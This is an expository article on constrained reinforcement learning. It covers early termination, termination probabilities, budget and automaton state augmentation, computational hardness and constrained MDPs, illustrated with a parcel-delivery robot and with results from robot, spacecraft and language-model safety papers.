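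The remaining experiments used tasks that allow some cost. In one, an agent collects apples and may hit one bomb every ten games on average. Sun and colleagues ended the run at the first bomb, in effect replacing the limit of 0.1 bombs per game with zero. This approach gave the best combination of high reward and low cost across three such tasks. On a driving task, it even beat a version that kept the allowance and put the remaining budget in the state.

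They also describe a case where ending the episode early must fail. An agent starts inside a closed ring of forbidden ground and must cross it to finish the task, and the constraint allows one crossing. If the first crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns anything about the world outside the ring.

On these tasks, lower values of $r_e$ made the agents more cautious, reducing both cost and reward. Proposition 1 requires only that $r_e$ be low enough, but in practice an extremely low value may make a learner avoid risky places that it needs to pass through.

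An agent whose episodes end at every violation also never practises what to do after one. Sun and colleagues accept this on the grounds that an ideal policy never breaks the constraint. But if somebody pushes the parcel robot onto the wet floor, it will have had no training in what to do next.

### Discounting as a constant chance of termination

Termination need not be all or nothing. An ordinary MDP already contains a milder version, in the form of the discount factor.

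Suppose that an agent does not discount at all, but every step has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of being the last, whatever the agent does. If $T$ is the last step on which it collects a reward, counting from 0, then the run reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, and the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr(T \ge t)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t]$$

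This is the ordinary discounted return. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as a 1% chance, after every step, of entering an absorbing state with no further reward. An episode with that chance of ending lasts 100 steps on average.

If breaking a constraint ends the episode with probability $\delta$, the effective discount factor at that step falls from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\delta)$. The early-terminated MDP with $r_e = 0$ is the extreme case, where $\delta = 1$ for any violation. Smaller values of $\delta$ reduce the weight on future rewards without eliminating it.

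### Constraints as Terminations

In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) used this idea to train Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. They used more than 60 constraint terms, covering joint torques, speeds, contact forces, collisions and walking style. A robot that has just started learning always breaks at least one of these. When they ended the run at any violation, as Sun and colleagues had done, the robot learned nothing and earned a reward of 0.

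In their method, the probability of termination rises with the size of the violation:

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\, \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, or zero if it does not. The scale $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest violation of that limit in recent training data, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The designer chooses $p_i^{\max}$, the highest probability of termination that constraint $i$ can cause. The agent then maximises

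$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(\prod_{t'=0}^{t} \gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\right) r_t\right]$$

For example, Solo-12's torque limit is 3 newton-metres. If a joint applies 4, the excess is 1. If the largest recent excess is 2 and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25, then $\delta = 0.25 \times 1/2 = 0.125$. The current reward and all later ones count for 12.5% less.

The simulated robot keeps walking after a violation, so it can practise recovering. The learning algorithm accounts for termination by multiplying the reward by $1-\delta$ and replacing its yes-or-no marker for the end of a run with $\delta$. Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p^{\max}$ to 1 for collisions and excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They also assume that rewards are never negative, so the robot can't gain by ending a run early.

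On flat ground in simulation, the trained robot received a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% for a more complicated constrained algorithm. Setting $p^{\max}$ to 1 for every constraint again gave a reward of 0.

On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 79% of attempts at stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot, and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. It did worst at climbing stairs sideways, where the robot often stood still and only 42.5% of attempts succeeded. A second version also made the required walking speed a constraint, so that standing still was a violation. It succeeded in 91% of all attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

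These are low rates, but they aren't zero, and nothing in the method makes them zero. The delivery example shows why. If crossing the wet floor has a termination probability of $\delta$, the short route is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (1-\delta) \times 10 = 10 - \delta$$

So the constraint lowers the value of the short route from 10 to between 9 and 10, and the long route is still worth 6. Even if crossing the wet floor always ended the episode, the robot would change routes only if it did so on more than 40% of deliveries.

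The method works much better when the agent has a lot to lose. Suppose that the robot makes one delivery after another, with a discount factor of 0.99 per delivery, and that termination costs it all later deliveries too. Always taking the long route is worth $6/(1-0.99) = 600$. Always taking the short route is worth

$$\frac{10 - \delta}{1 - 0.99\,(1 - 0.1\,\delta)}$$

which is 1,000 if $\delta = 0$ but only about 83 if $\delta = 1$. The robot now prefers the long route as soon as $\delta$ exceeds about 0.07. A walking robot that earns reward at every step is in this position, which helps to explain why mild termination probabilities worked on Solo-12. The same setting would do nothing for a robot whose run ends with its first delivery.

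### The constraint that termination stands for

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) worked out what problem such a learner solves. They call $1-\delta$ the probability of continuing and imagine checking on the agent at a random time, drawn from the same distribution that makes discounting equivalent to termination. The corresponding constraint is that the agent must have "survived" to that time, without termination, with at least a chosen probability $\rho$. This is not a hard constraint, because it limits a probability averaged over time.

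To enforce a particular $\rho$, the designer adds a suitable constant $\eta$ to the reward at every step. The agent loses this constant on termination, so it rewards survival. In the single-delivery example, suppose the designer adds $\eta$ to the reward for each completed delivery and ends the run at the wet floor with $r_e = 0$. The long route is worth $6 + \eta$ and the short route $0.9 \times (10 + \eta)$, so the robot switches to the long route when $\eta$ exceeds 30. This matches the earlier threshold of −30, because raising the reward for success has the same effect as lowering the reward for termination. With $\delta = 0.25$ instead of 1, $\eta$ would have to exceed 150.

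Ending the episode with a fixed probability at each violation cannot reproduce a budget either, because a violation has the same effect whether it is the first or the fiftieth. Milosevic and colleagues show that enforcing an exact budget requires including the accumulated cost in the state. They also construct a small MDP in which the survival probability stays the same while the average total cost grows without bound, so a designer who monitors only terminations could miss this growth.

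### Later robots and two ways to fail

Since 2025, researchers have applied the method to several other machines. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (Stępień, Kourdis et al., 2025) uses it to limit how hard robots hit the ground. For a simulated humanoid, it cut the time over the limit from 0.72% to 0.02%, but falls rose from 0.02% to 0.34% of runs. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a walking robot with an arm, designed for work on the Moon.

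*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a follow-up on lunar robots, notes that only the worst violation counts at any moment, because the formula for $\delta$ takes a maximum. A robot that is already breaking one limit badly therefore doesn't increase $\delta$ by breaking others less badly. This lets a designer add constraints without making termination too likely.

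The scale $c_i^{\max}$ can cause a less visible failure when one phase of a task produces much larger violations than another. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú et al., 2026) trains a simulated spacecraft to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it and stop its rotation. The spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while gripping, but it has to approach at about 0.1. If the limit applies throughout, the approach produces violations of about 0.09, which set the scale. An excess drift of 0.01 during the grip then gives a ratio of only 0.11 and, with $p^{\max} = 0.25$, a termination probability of about 0.03, so the constraint has almost no effect in the phase it was meant for.

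They split the constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. With $p^{\max} = 0.5$ for the tight limit, the same drift gives a termination probability of about 0.5. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials, compared with 23.8% when a single constraint switched between the two limits but kept one scale.

A second failure appears when the goal lies in a region where violations are likely. Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, trained spacecraft to dock, with a speed limit close to the docking port. Their agents learned to hover just outside the goal. To see why, suppose that hovering earns $R$ per step with no risk, while staying at the goal earns $r_G$ per step with termination probability $\delta$. The agent prefers to hover if

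$$R > \kappa\, r_G, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(1-\delta)(1-\gamma)}{(1-\gamma) + \gamma\delta}$$

Without termination, $\kappa = 1$, so the agent hovers only if hovering yields more reward than docking. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.3$, $\kappa$ is about 0.023, and the agent hovers even if hovering yields only a fortieth as much reward. In their task it yielded 99% as much. The formula probably exaggerates the effect, because it holds only if the violation continues for as long as the craft stays at the goal, and a craft at rest no longer breaks a speed limit.

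The effect in training was still severe. In simulations of a floating test platform, agents trained with Constraints as Terminations met the constraints 99.4% of the time but never completed a docking. Arora and colleagues added a second value estimate that tracks only time spent correctly docked and ignores terminations. Agents then docked and held position in 91% of runs and met the constraints 98.8% of the time. On the physical platform, the new method reached and held the docking position in three of four runs, while the original did so in none of its four. That is too few runs to establish a difference on hardware (p = 0.14), but the results are consistent with the simulations.

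## Adding memory for budgets and rules about order

Suppose the parcel robot works shifts of three deliveries, and no shift may contain more than one wet-floor crossing. Neither deletion nor termination can express this limit in the MDP as it stands. When the robot begins its third delivery, the short route should be available only if the robot hasn't already crossed the wet floor during that shift. But the robot is in the same state, Start, whether or not it has crossed, and $A(\text{Start})$ can't be two different sets.

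Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) illustrate the same problem with a map in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*. A robot has to cross a hazardous area to reach its goal, and every moment inside uses up part of a budget. Two intersecting paths each stay within the budget, but a robot that reaches the intersection on one path and leaves on the other may exceed the budget. The robot's position alone therefore does not determine where it may go next.

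The remedy is state augmentation. The designer adds the remaining budget $b$ to the state, and the dynamics subtract each cost as it occurs:

$$P'\big((s', b-c) \mid (s,b), a\big) = P(s', c \mid s, a)$$

Here $P(s', c \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ at cost $c$. The limit on past behavior, "at most one crossing so far", has become a ban on present states with $b < 0$, which the deletion algorithm can enforce.

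### One crossing in three deliveries

Let $V(n, b)$ be the best expected reward with $n$ deliveries left and $b$ crossings still allowed. With no budget left, the algorithm deletes the short route, so $V(n, 0) = 6n$. With one crossing left, both routes are open:

$$V(n,1) = \max\big\{\, 6 + V(n-1,1),\;\; 10 + 0.9\,V(n-1,1) + 0.1\,V(n-1,0) \,\big\}$$

with $V(0, b) = 0$. The values follow from the bottom up.

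| Deliveries left | No crossing left | One left, long route now | One left, short route now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 18 | 25.6 | 28.84 |

The robot takes the short route until its first crossing and the long route after that, earning an average of 28.84 per shift. An unconstrained robot would earn 30 but break the limit on 2.8% of shifts.

Including the budget variable raises the achievable reward a lot here. A policy that depends only on the delivery number can use the short route for only one delivery per shift, because two short routes could lead to two crossings. It earns $10 + 6 + 6 = 22$. A policy that depends on neither the delivery number nor the budget has to treat every delivery the same way, so it can never take the short route and earns 18. Randomising doesn't help either policy, since any chance of two short routes in a shift brings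 some chance of two crossings.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Jeremy McMahan and Xiaojin Zhu, proves that policies without memory of past cost can be arbitrarily bad, even with one state, two actions and two steps. For example, suppose the first step has cost 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second step, one action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the other has reward $M$ and cost 1. With a budget of 1, an agent that remembers the first cost can get an average reward of $M/2$, and one that doesn't can only get 0.

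McMahan and Zhu also prove that the total so far is all the memory an agent needs. For a limit that must hold at every step of every run, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the step, the state and the cumulative cost $\bar c$. They find it by solving an ordinary MDP in which the permitted actions are

$$\bar A(s, \bar c) = \{\, a : \Pr[\bar c + c \le B \mid s, a] = 1 \,\}$$

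where $B$ is the budget. This check looks only one step ahead. It is enough if every state has an action that costs nothing, as Start has the long route. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) relies on this condition: doing nothing is always possible and always free, so masking the unaffordable actions guarantees the resource budget. The paper separates such budgets from constraints like avoiding collisions, which depend on what chance does next.

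If every action in a state uses some of the budget, an agent can arrive there with none left and have no permitted action. This is the same problem as in the loading bay, and the planner solves it the same way, by working backward from the dead ends.

### Discounted budgets and an infinite cost

Robots with continuous states and unknown dynamics need a version that a learning algorithm can use. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, supplied one; the name is short for "safety augmented". Their agent minimises a task cost and incurs a safety cost $l_t \ge 0$ at each step. The discounted sum of safety costs must not exceed a budget $d$ on any run, except with probability zero. The budget remaining after step $t$ is

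$$w_t = d - \sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma_l^k\, l_k$$

where $\gamma_l$ is a discount factor for safety costs. This quantity is awkward to put in the state, because each update subtracts $\gamma_l^t\, l_t$ and so depends on the clock. Sootla and colleagues therefore track a rescaled version, $z_t = w_{t-1}/\gamma_l^t$, which starts at $z_0 = d$ and obeys

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{w_{t-1} - \gamma_l^t\, l_t}{\gamma_l^{t+1}} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}$$

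The next value now depends only on $z_t$ and the current safety cost, not on the time step, so the augmented state is Markov. Because safety costs are never negative, a run meets the limit exactly when $z_t \ge 0$ at every step.

If $\gamma_l$ is below 1, dividing by it makes the remaining budget grow over time. With $d = 1$ and $\gamma_l = 0.9$ per delivery, a robot that crosses the wet floor at $t = 5$ has enough budget to cross it again at $t = 9$. A limit on the number of crossings therefore requires $\gamma_l = 1$, which Sootla and colleagues used for their method in all their experiments.

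To enforce the limit, they change the task cost:

$$\tilde c(s_t, z_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} c(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ +\infty & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

For deterministic problems, the equivalence with the original constrained problem is immediate (Theorem 1). Theorems 2 and 3 cover stochastic problems. Theorem 2 replaces the infinite cost with a finite number $n$. Under mild conditions on continuity and boundedness, the Bellman equation holds for every such $n$, an optimal policy needs only $s$ and $z$, and the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-cost problem as $n$ grows. Theorem 3 says that if an optimal policy for the infinite-cost problem has a finite expected cost, it also solves the original problem and keeps within the budget with probability 1. It keeps within the budget because any chance of overspending would make its expected cost infinite, and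 it solves the original problem because it minimises the same task cost.

The theorems guarantee safety for an infinite $n$, but a computer has to use a finite one. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a large $n$ may not be good enough in some settings. In the delivery shift, suppose that the robot receives $-n$ instead of the usual reward for the delivery that breaks the budget and for any later one. On the last delivery, with no budget left, the robot faces the same choice as under early termination, so it respects the limit only if $n$ exceeds 30, or a higher threshold if crossings are rarer.

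Sauté RL tracks the budget in the transition dynamics but enforces it through the reward. McMahan and Zhu instead use the budget to delete actions. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) does this for offline learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data. It uses the same budget update but deletes the actions that the remaining budget rules out. Deleting actions needs no $n$, but it requires knowing or estimating in advance how much of the budget each action can use.

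### How well it works with neural networks

An advantage of changing the MDP is that the learning algorithm can stay as it is. Sootla and colleagues wrote Sauté RL as a wrapper around the environment and combined it with five existing algorithms. In one task, an agent swings a pendulum upright and incurs safety costs near a certain angle. They trained each method from five random seeds and tested the policies on 100 trajectories. With the wrapper, the three standard algorithms PPO, TRPO and SAC never exceeded the budget. Algorithms built to limit the average cost did exceed it on some trajectories. (A hundred clean trajectories still allow a violation rate of up to about 3%.)

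On a double pendulum, the algorithms with a limit on the average learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average met the limit, but it hid wide variation between individual runs, some of which were about as unsafe as those of an agent without any constraint.

When the researchers removed the budget from the state but kept the penalty, the agent on the double pendulum became too cautious. It left much of its budget unspent and did worse at the task, much like the delivery policies that earn 22 and 18. The same change did little harm on the single pendulum, where the test runs all started from nearly the same position. The budget ran down in nearly the same way each time, so including the remaining amount in the state offered little benefit.

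The finite stand-in did not fully behave as the theory predicts. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but at 10,000 and 100,000 some runs went over again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems from mixing such large numbers with the ordinary task costs, which lie between 0 and 1 in this environment. A few runs also went over budget on Safety Gym, a set of harder navigation tasks with dozens of sensor readings. The "with probability one" guarantee therefore holds for the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates.

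Because the budget is the starting value of $z$, a designer can change it after training, which methods with a fixed limit don't allow. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, except in some runs that exceeded the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 produced safer policies than training only with a budget of 60.

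### Safety while the agent is still learning

Adding memory doesn't prevent violations during training, because the agent learns that overspending is bad by overspending. Sootla and colleagues list these violations among the problems that Sauté RL doesn't address.

Their follow-up, the paper with the intersecting paths, tries to reduce the damage by changing the budget during training. They had noticed that agents with small budgets produced smaller bursts of cost early in training, so their method, Simmer, starts with a strict budget and raises it toward the real one. A fixed schedule can't react if the agent starts misbehaving, so they propose two automatic schedules.

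The first schedule uses a proportional-integral controller, a standard device from control engineering. After each round of training, it compares the scheduled budget with the cost the agent incurred. The next budget rises if the cost was below the budget and falls if it was above, and the size of the change depends on the latest error and the sum of recent ones. The second schedule comes from a small reinforcement learner whose states are the possible budgets and whose three actions are to lower, keep or raise the current one. It receives a reward of 2 for lowering the budget after an unsafe round or raising it after a very safe one, and a penalty of 1 for moving it in the wrong direction.

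In Sootla and colleagues' experiments, this helped with both the average limit and the limit on every run. But they do not expect it to eliminate violations. They write that an agent with no initial model of its environment will almost certainly visit unsafe regions while it learns, so they aim to make such visits rarer.

### Rules about order

A budget needs a number in the state. A rule about the order of events needs a finite automaton, which is a small machine with a fixed list of states that moves from one to another as events occur. The designer runs it alongside the MDP and adds its current state $q$ to the agent's:

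$$P'\big((s', q') \mid (s,q), a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, e) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $e$ is the event produced by the transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition function. The combined process is the product of the MDP and the automaton.

For example, a rule might require the robot to use the long route for its next delivery after crossing the wet floor, so that its wheels can dry. The automaton for this rule has three states.

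| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Delivery without a crossing | Dry |
| Dry | Delivery with a crossing | Wet |
| Wet | Delivery by the long route | Dry |
| Wet | Robot sets out on the short route | Broken |
| Broken | Anything | Broken |

The designer forbids "Broken" and runs the deletion algorithm on the product, which removes the short route when the wheels are wet and leaves it when they are dry. With $n$ deliveries left, the short route is the better choice for a dry robot, so

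$$V(n, \text{Dry}) = 10 + 0.9\,V(n-1,\text{Dry}) + 0.1\,V(n-1,\text{Wet}), \qquad V(n,\text{Wet}) = 6 + V(n-1,\text{Dry})$$

Over three deliveries, a robot that starts dry earns 29.24 on average. A policy that uses only the delivery number can earn at most 26, by taking the short route, then the long one, then the short one. A policy that cannot use even the delivery number must always take the long route, which earns 18.

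Quint, Xu and colleagues built a general system of this kind in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019). A translation function turns each transition into a symbol, an automaton reads the symbols, and a third function assigns a cost to each automaton state. One of their rules forbids dithering, which means moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. The automaton has to track only how much of this pattern the latest moves have completed.

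For strict rules, Quint and colleagues' system checks the agent's chosen action against the automaton. If the action would put the automaton in a forbidden state, the system tries the agent's next-best action. This is enough for the rules about dithering and wet wheels, because the agent's choice of action determines whether it breaks them. It would not be enough for a ban on entering the wet floor, because whether the agent enters depends on where the short route happens to lead. Quint and colleagues note that such cases require knowledge of the dynamics.

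They also tested automata with softer limits on twelve Safety Gym tasks. They compared two versions of an agent with a limit on average cost, one of which also received the automaton state as an input. That version committed fewer violations on nine of the tasks and earned more reward on seven. On one task, in which a robot has to reach a goal, violations fell from 93% to 43% of an unconstrained agent's, while reward fell from 92% to 75%. The automaton tracked the distance to the nearest hazard, which the robot's sensors already measure. It added no real memory, so the benefit probably came from presenting the danger in a form that is easier to learn from.

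Deletion can enforce only part of a rule such as "stay off the road until the light is green". It can keep the robot off the road, but it can't make the light change or make the robot set off afterwards. For each automaton state, *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) derives a safety condition that must stay true and a second condition that must eventually become true for the task to proceed. It derives the safety conditions by finding the automaton states from which no path leads to success and ruling out moves into them. The agent must pursue the second condition as a goal. A designer who needs a guarantee for the second condition can set a deadline, such as "deliver within 20 steps". Missing a deadline is a definite event, so the dynamics can forbid it, but the state must then include a step counter.

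### What the memory costs

Every added variable multiplies the number of states. A budget of one crossing doubles it, a budget of ten multiplies it by 11, and five separate budgets of ten multiply it by $11^5$, or about 161,000. Adding automata multiplies the number of states in the same way. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), which adds a budget variable for problems with uncertain transition probabilities, also warns that computing time depends on the size of the augmented state space.

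For budgets, planning time depends on how many different totals the agent can face at any one step, which McMahan and Zhu call the cost diversity, $D$. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, runs of $H$ steps and at most $n$ possible costs per action, exact planning takes time proportional to $H S^2 A n D$. Wet-floor crossings all cost 1, so a budget of $B$ crossings gives at most $B + 1$ totals and $D$ stays small. If the costs are arbitrary decimals, almost every combination of past choices gives a different total, so each further yes-or-no choice can double the number of totals. In one of McMahan and Zhu's tests, 15 such choices with random costs allowed up to $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ totals, and the exact method took about a minute.

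A better algorithm wouldn't remove this difficulty entirely, because the problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case. In the knapsack problem, one chooses items to maximise their total value while keeping their total weight within a limit. In the equivalent MDP, step $i$ offers item $i$, with its value as the reward, its weight as the cost, and the weight limit as the budget. The best policy within the budget then gives the best way to pack. Finding an optimal policy is therefore NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every instance unless P = NP. With two budgets, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that meets both. Limits on average cost are much easier to handle, since linear programming can find the best randomised policy in polynomial time.

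If a small overrun is acceptable, the hardness largely disappears. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of some unit $\ell$, so the agent tracks far fewer possible totals. Over $H$ steps, the rounded total can fall short of the true one by at most $H\ell$. With $\ell = \epsilon/H$, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the budget and never overspends by more than $\epsilon$. With a tolerance of 10% of the budget, a test with 100 steps took two seconds.

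A designer who can't accept any overrun can run the same method with a budget of $B - \epsilon$. The true budget then holds, but the reward may be much lower, because the best achievable reward can drop sharply when the budget shrinks slightly. For the delivery shift, lowering the budget from 1 crossing to 0.99 rules out the short route and cuts the reward from 28.84 to 18. In McMahan and Zhu's random tests, the strict and lenient versions earned nearly the same reward, so such drops may be uncommon when costs vary smoothly.

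McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to limits on average cost and on the probability of failure. For an average, the remaining budget of the current run is the wrong thing to remember, since the average also depends on runs that went differently. McMahan's agent instead hands out budgets in advance. In state $s$ with an allowance $b$ for expected future cost, it chooses an action and also an allowance $b_{s'}$ for each possible next state, such that

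$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b$$

Suppose the parcel robot may cross the wet floor 0.2 times per shift on average. Taking the short route once uses 0.1 of the 0.2, and the robot can reserve the other 0.1 for later whether or not it crosses. It can then take the short route twice per shift even if it crossed the wet floor on the first trip, whereas the hard budget would have closed the route after that crossing.

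Choosing all these allowances at once is a knapsack problem. McMahan's algorithm chooses the allowance for one next state at a time and rounds as it goes. For a fixed number of constraints, it runs in polynomial time and finds a policy that earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds each limit by at most $\epsilon$. The running time grows as $1/\epsilon^{3m}$ for $m$ constraints, so with two constraints, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the running time by 64. If the number of constraints can grow with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that approximately satisfies them is NP-hard.

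### A running total for a long-run average

Some tasks never end, so no budget can cover a whole run. The limit then applies to the long-run average, such as one crossing per 20 deliveries. A common approach is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each crossing and adjusts the size of the penalty during learning. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that every change in the penalty alters the reward and thus all the value estimates, which makes it harder to prove that the agent learns quickly.

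They put the information in the state instead. Let $u_t$ be the amount by which step $t$ exceeds the permitted average, negative if it falls below. The added variable is the running total, $z_{t+1} = z_t + u_t$, rounded to a grid. The agent's reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \big[\Phi(z_{t+1}) - \Phi(z_t)\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is zero for $z \le 0$, rises as $\Lambda z^2/2W$ up to $z = W$, and continues as a straight line of slope $\Lambda$. This shape is a Huber potential. The agent pays for increasing an excess and gets a refund for reducing it. Over $T$ steps, starting from $z_1 = 0$, the intermediate terms cancel:

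$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \Phi(z_{T+1})$$

Only the final excess counts. The proof requires the penalty at each step to stay bounded, however large the excess becomes. The linear part of the curve provides this bound, which a purely quadratic curve would not.

In the parcel robot example, each short route counts as its expected 0.1 crossings, and the limit is 0.05 per delivery. Each short route therefore adds 0.05 to $z$, and each long route subtracts 0.05. With rewards scaled to 1 for the short route and 0.6 for the long one, and the paper's settings for 10,000 deliveries ($W = \sqrt{T} = 100$ and $\Lambda = 40$), a robot that already knows the dynamics takes the short route until $z$ reaches about 10. After that, the penalty for another short route outweighs its extra 0.4 of reward, so the robot uses the two routes equally often. It ends with about 510 expected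 crossings, against a limit of 500.

The method allows some excess of this kind. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the regret and the total violation grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the violation per step shrinks toward zero. Earlier methods that were practical to compute had bounds of order $T^{2/3}$ in this setting, where the agent can get from any state that matters to any other. At a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the earlier bound is 10,000 and the new one is 1,000.

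$z$ is updated by a known formula, so the agent doesn't have to learn anything about it, and the extra states require more computation but no extra data. The grid has up to $4T^{3/2} + 1$ points, about 4 million for 10,000 steps, and the total running time grows as $T^{5/2}$. In a small simulated test with 32,000 steps, the method had lower regret and violation than the researchers' earlier algorithm, which used an adjustable penalty.

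The running total here serves a different purpose than in Sauté RL, where the limit applies to each run and the penalty for overspending is infinite in principle. In this method the penalty is always modest, and an agent can make up for past violations by being careful later. This method suits a limit on power consumption or average delay better than a limit on injuries.

### Budgets for language models

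A language model writes a response one token, or word fragment, at a time. One can treat this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adds a Sauté budget to this process. A separate model assigns a harm cost to the text as it grows, and the remaining budget follows the same update, $z_{t+1} = (z_t - l_t)/\gamma$. The paper extends the theorems of Sauté RL to show that an optimal policy with finite cost keeps every response within the budget with probability 1. The result still holds if the policy works from the language model's internal activations instead of the text.

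In this setting, the text so far already determines how much of the budget the response has used, so including the budget adds no information. It helps in practice because a small network can take one number as input instead of working out the harm from the whole text.

Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It samples several possible continuations, each a block of tokens, and keeps the best few. A small additional network predicts whether each continuation will end within the budget and how helpful the finished response will be. Continuations predicted to exceed the budget receive a large penalty. Ji and colleagues also tried adding the budget to methods that choose one token at a time, without looking ahead, and found it useless. The budget had no influence on the choice of token until it ran out, and by then the response could not be fixed. These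 methods made the one-step check without any information about which states were viable.

With a budget of 10 on a standard set of test prompts, InferenceGuard kept 100% of responses within budget for Beaver-7B-v3, a small model with prior safety training, and 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had no such training. Under the theorem, an optimal policy never exceeds the budget, but InferenceGuard only approximates one by choosing among a limited number of samples using a learned prediction. A response counts as "safe" if the cost model's total stays below 10, so harm that the cost model misses isn't counted. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, to future work.

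Later methods keep the idea of an explicit limit but drop the running budget. *Safety Game* (2025) objects that InferenceGuard needs access to the model's internals, which companies often do not provide. It scores finished candidate answers for safety and informativeness, then chooses among them under a safety budget. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) return to a penalty on harm, whose weight they estimate once from a small calibration set. The penalty works with many existing ways of choosing a response, and it did best when the system generated several complete responses and picked the highest-scoring one. But a fixed weight does not cap the harm of any single response, because enough helpfulness can outweigh the penalty.

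## When the limit is on average cost

A limit on average cost is harder to write into the transition dynamics than a budget on every run, which fits once the state includes the remaining budget. The dynamics determine what can happen within a run, but the average also depends on how often each kind of run occurs. Suppose the parcel robot may cross the wet floor 0.05 times per delivery on average. If the designer deletes the short route, the robot never crosses and uses none of the allowance. If the short route stays, the robot always takes it and crosses 0.1 times per delivery. The best policy within the limit takes the short route half the time, but a set of permitted actions only determines which routes the robot can take, not how often it takes each one.

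Designers usually express a limit on average cost with a constrained MDP (CMDP), which adds a condition that the policy must satisfy. Augmenting the state can also handle averages, as McMahan's allowances do, but a CMDP needs no extra state variables.

### The optimisation problem

With a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a limit $\xi$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \xi$$

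A designer with several costs adds one condition for each. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains that, unlike in an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy may have to randomise and can depend on where runs tend to start, though it still needs no memory.

Memory is unnecessary because the average reward and cost depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. The discounted visit frequency of a state-action pair is

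$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a)$$

For any policy with frequencies $x(s,a)$, even one that depends on the full history, the memoryless policy that picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$ has the same frequencies, and therefore the same average reward and cost.

The designer can then search over frequencies instead of policies. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$, the problem becomes

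$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,\xi$$

$$\text{and} \quad \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') + (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) = \sum_a x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s$$

The last line is a balance condition, under which the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The objective and constraints are linear in $x$, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The transition dynamics appear unchanged in the balance condition, and the limit on cost is a separate constraint.

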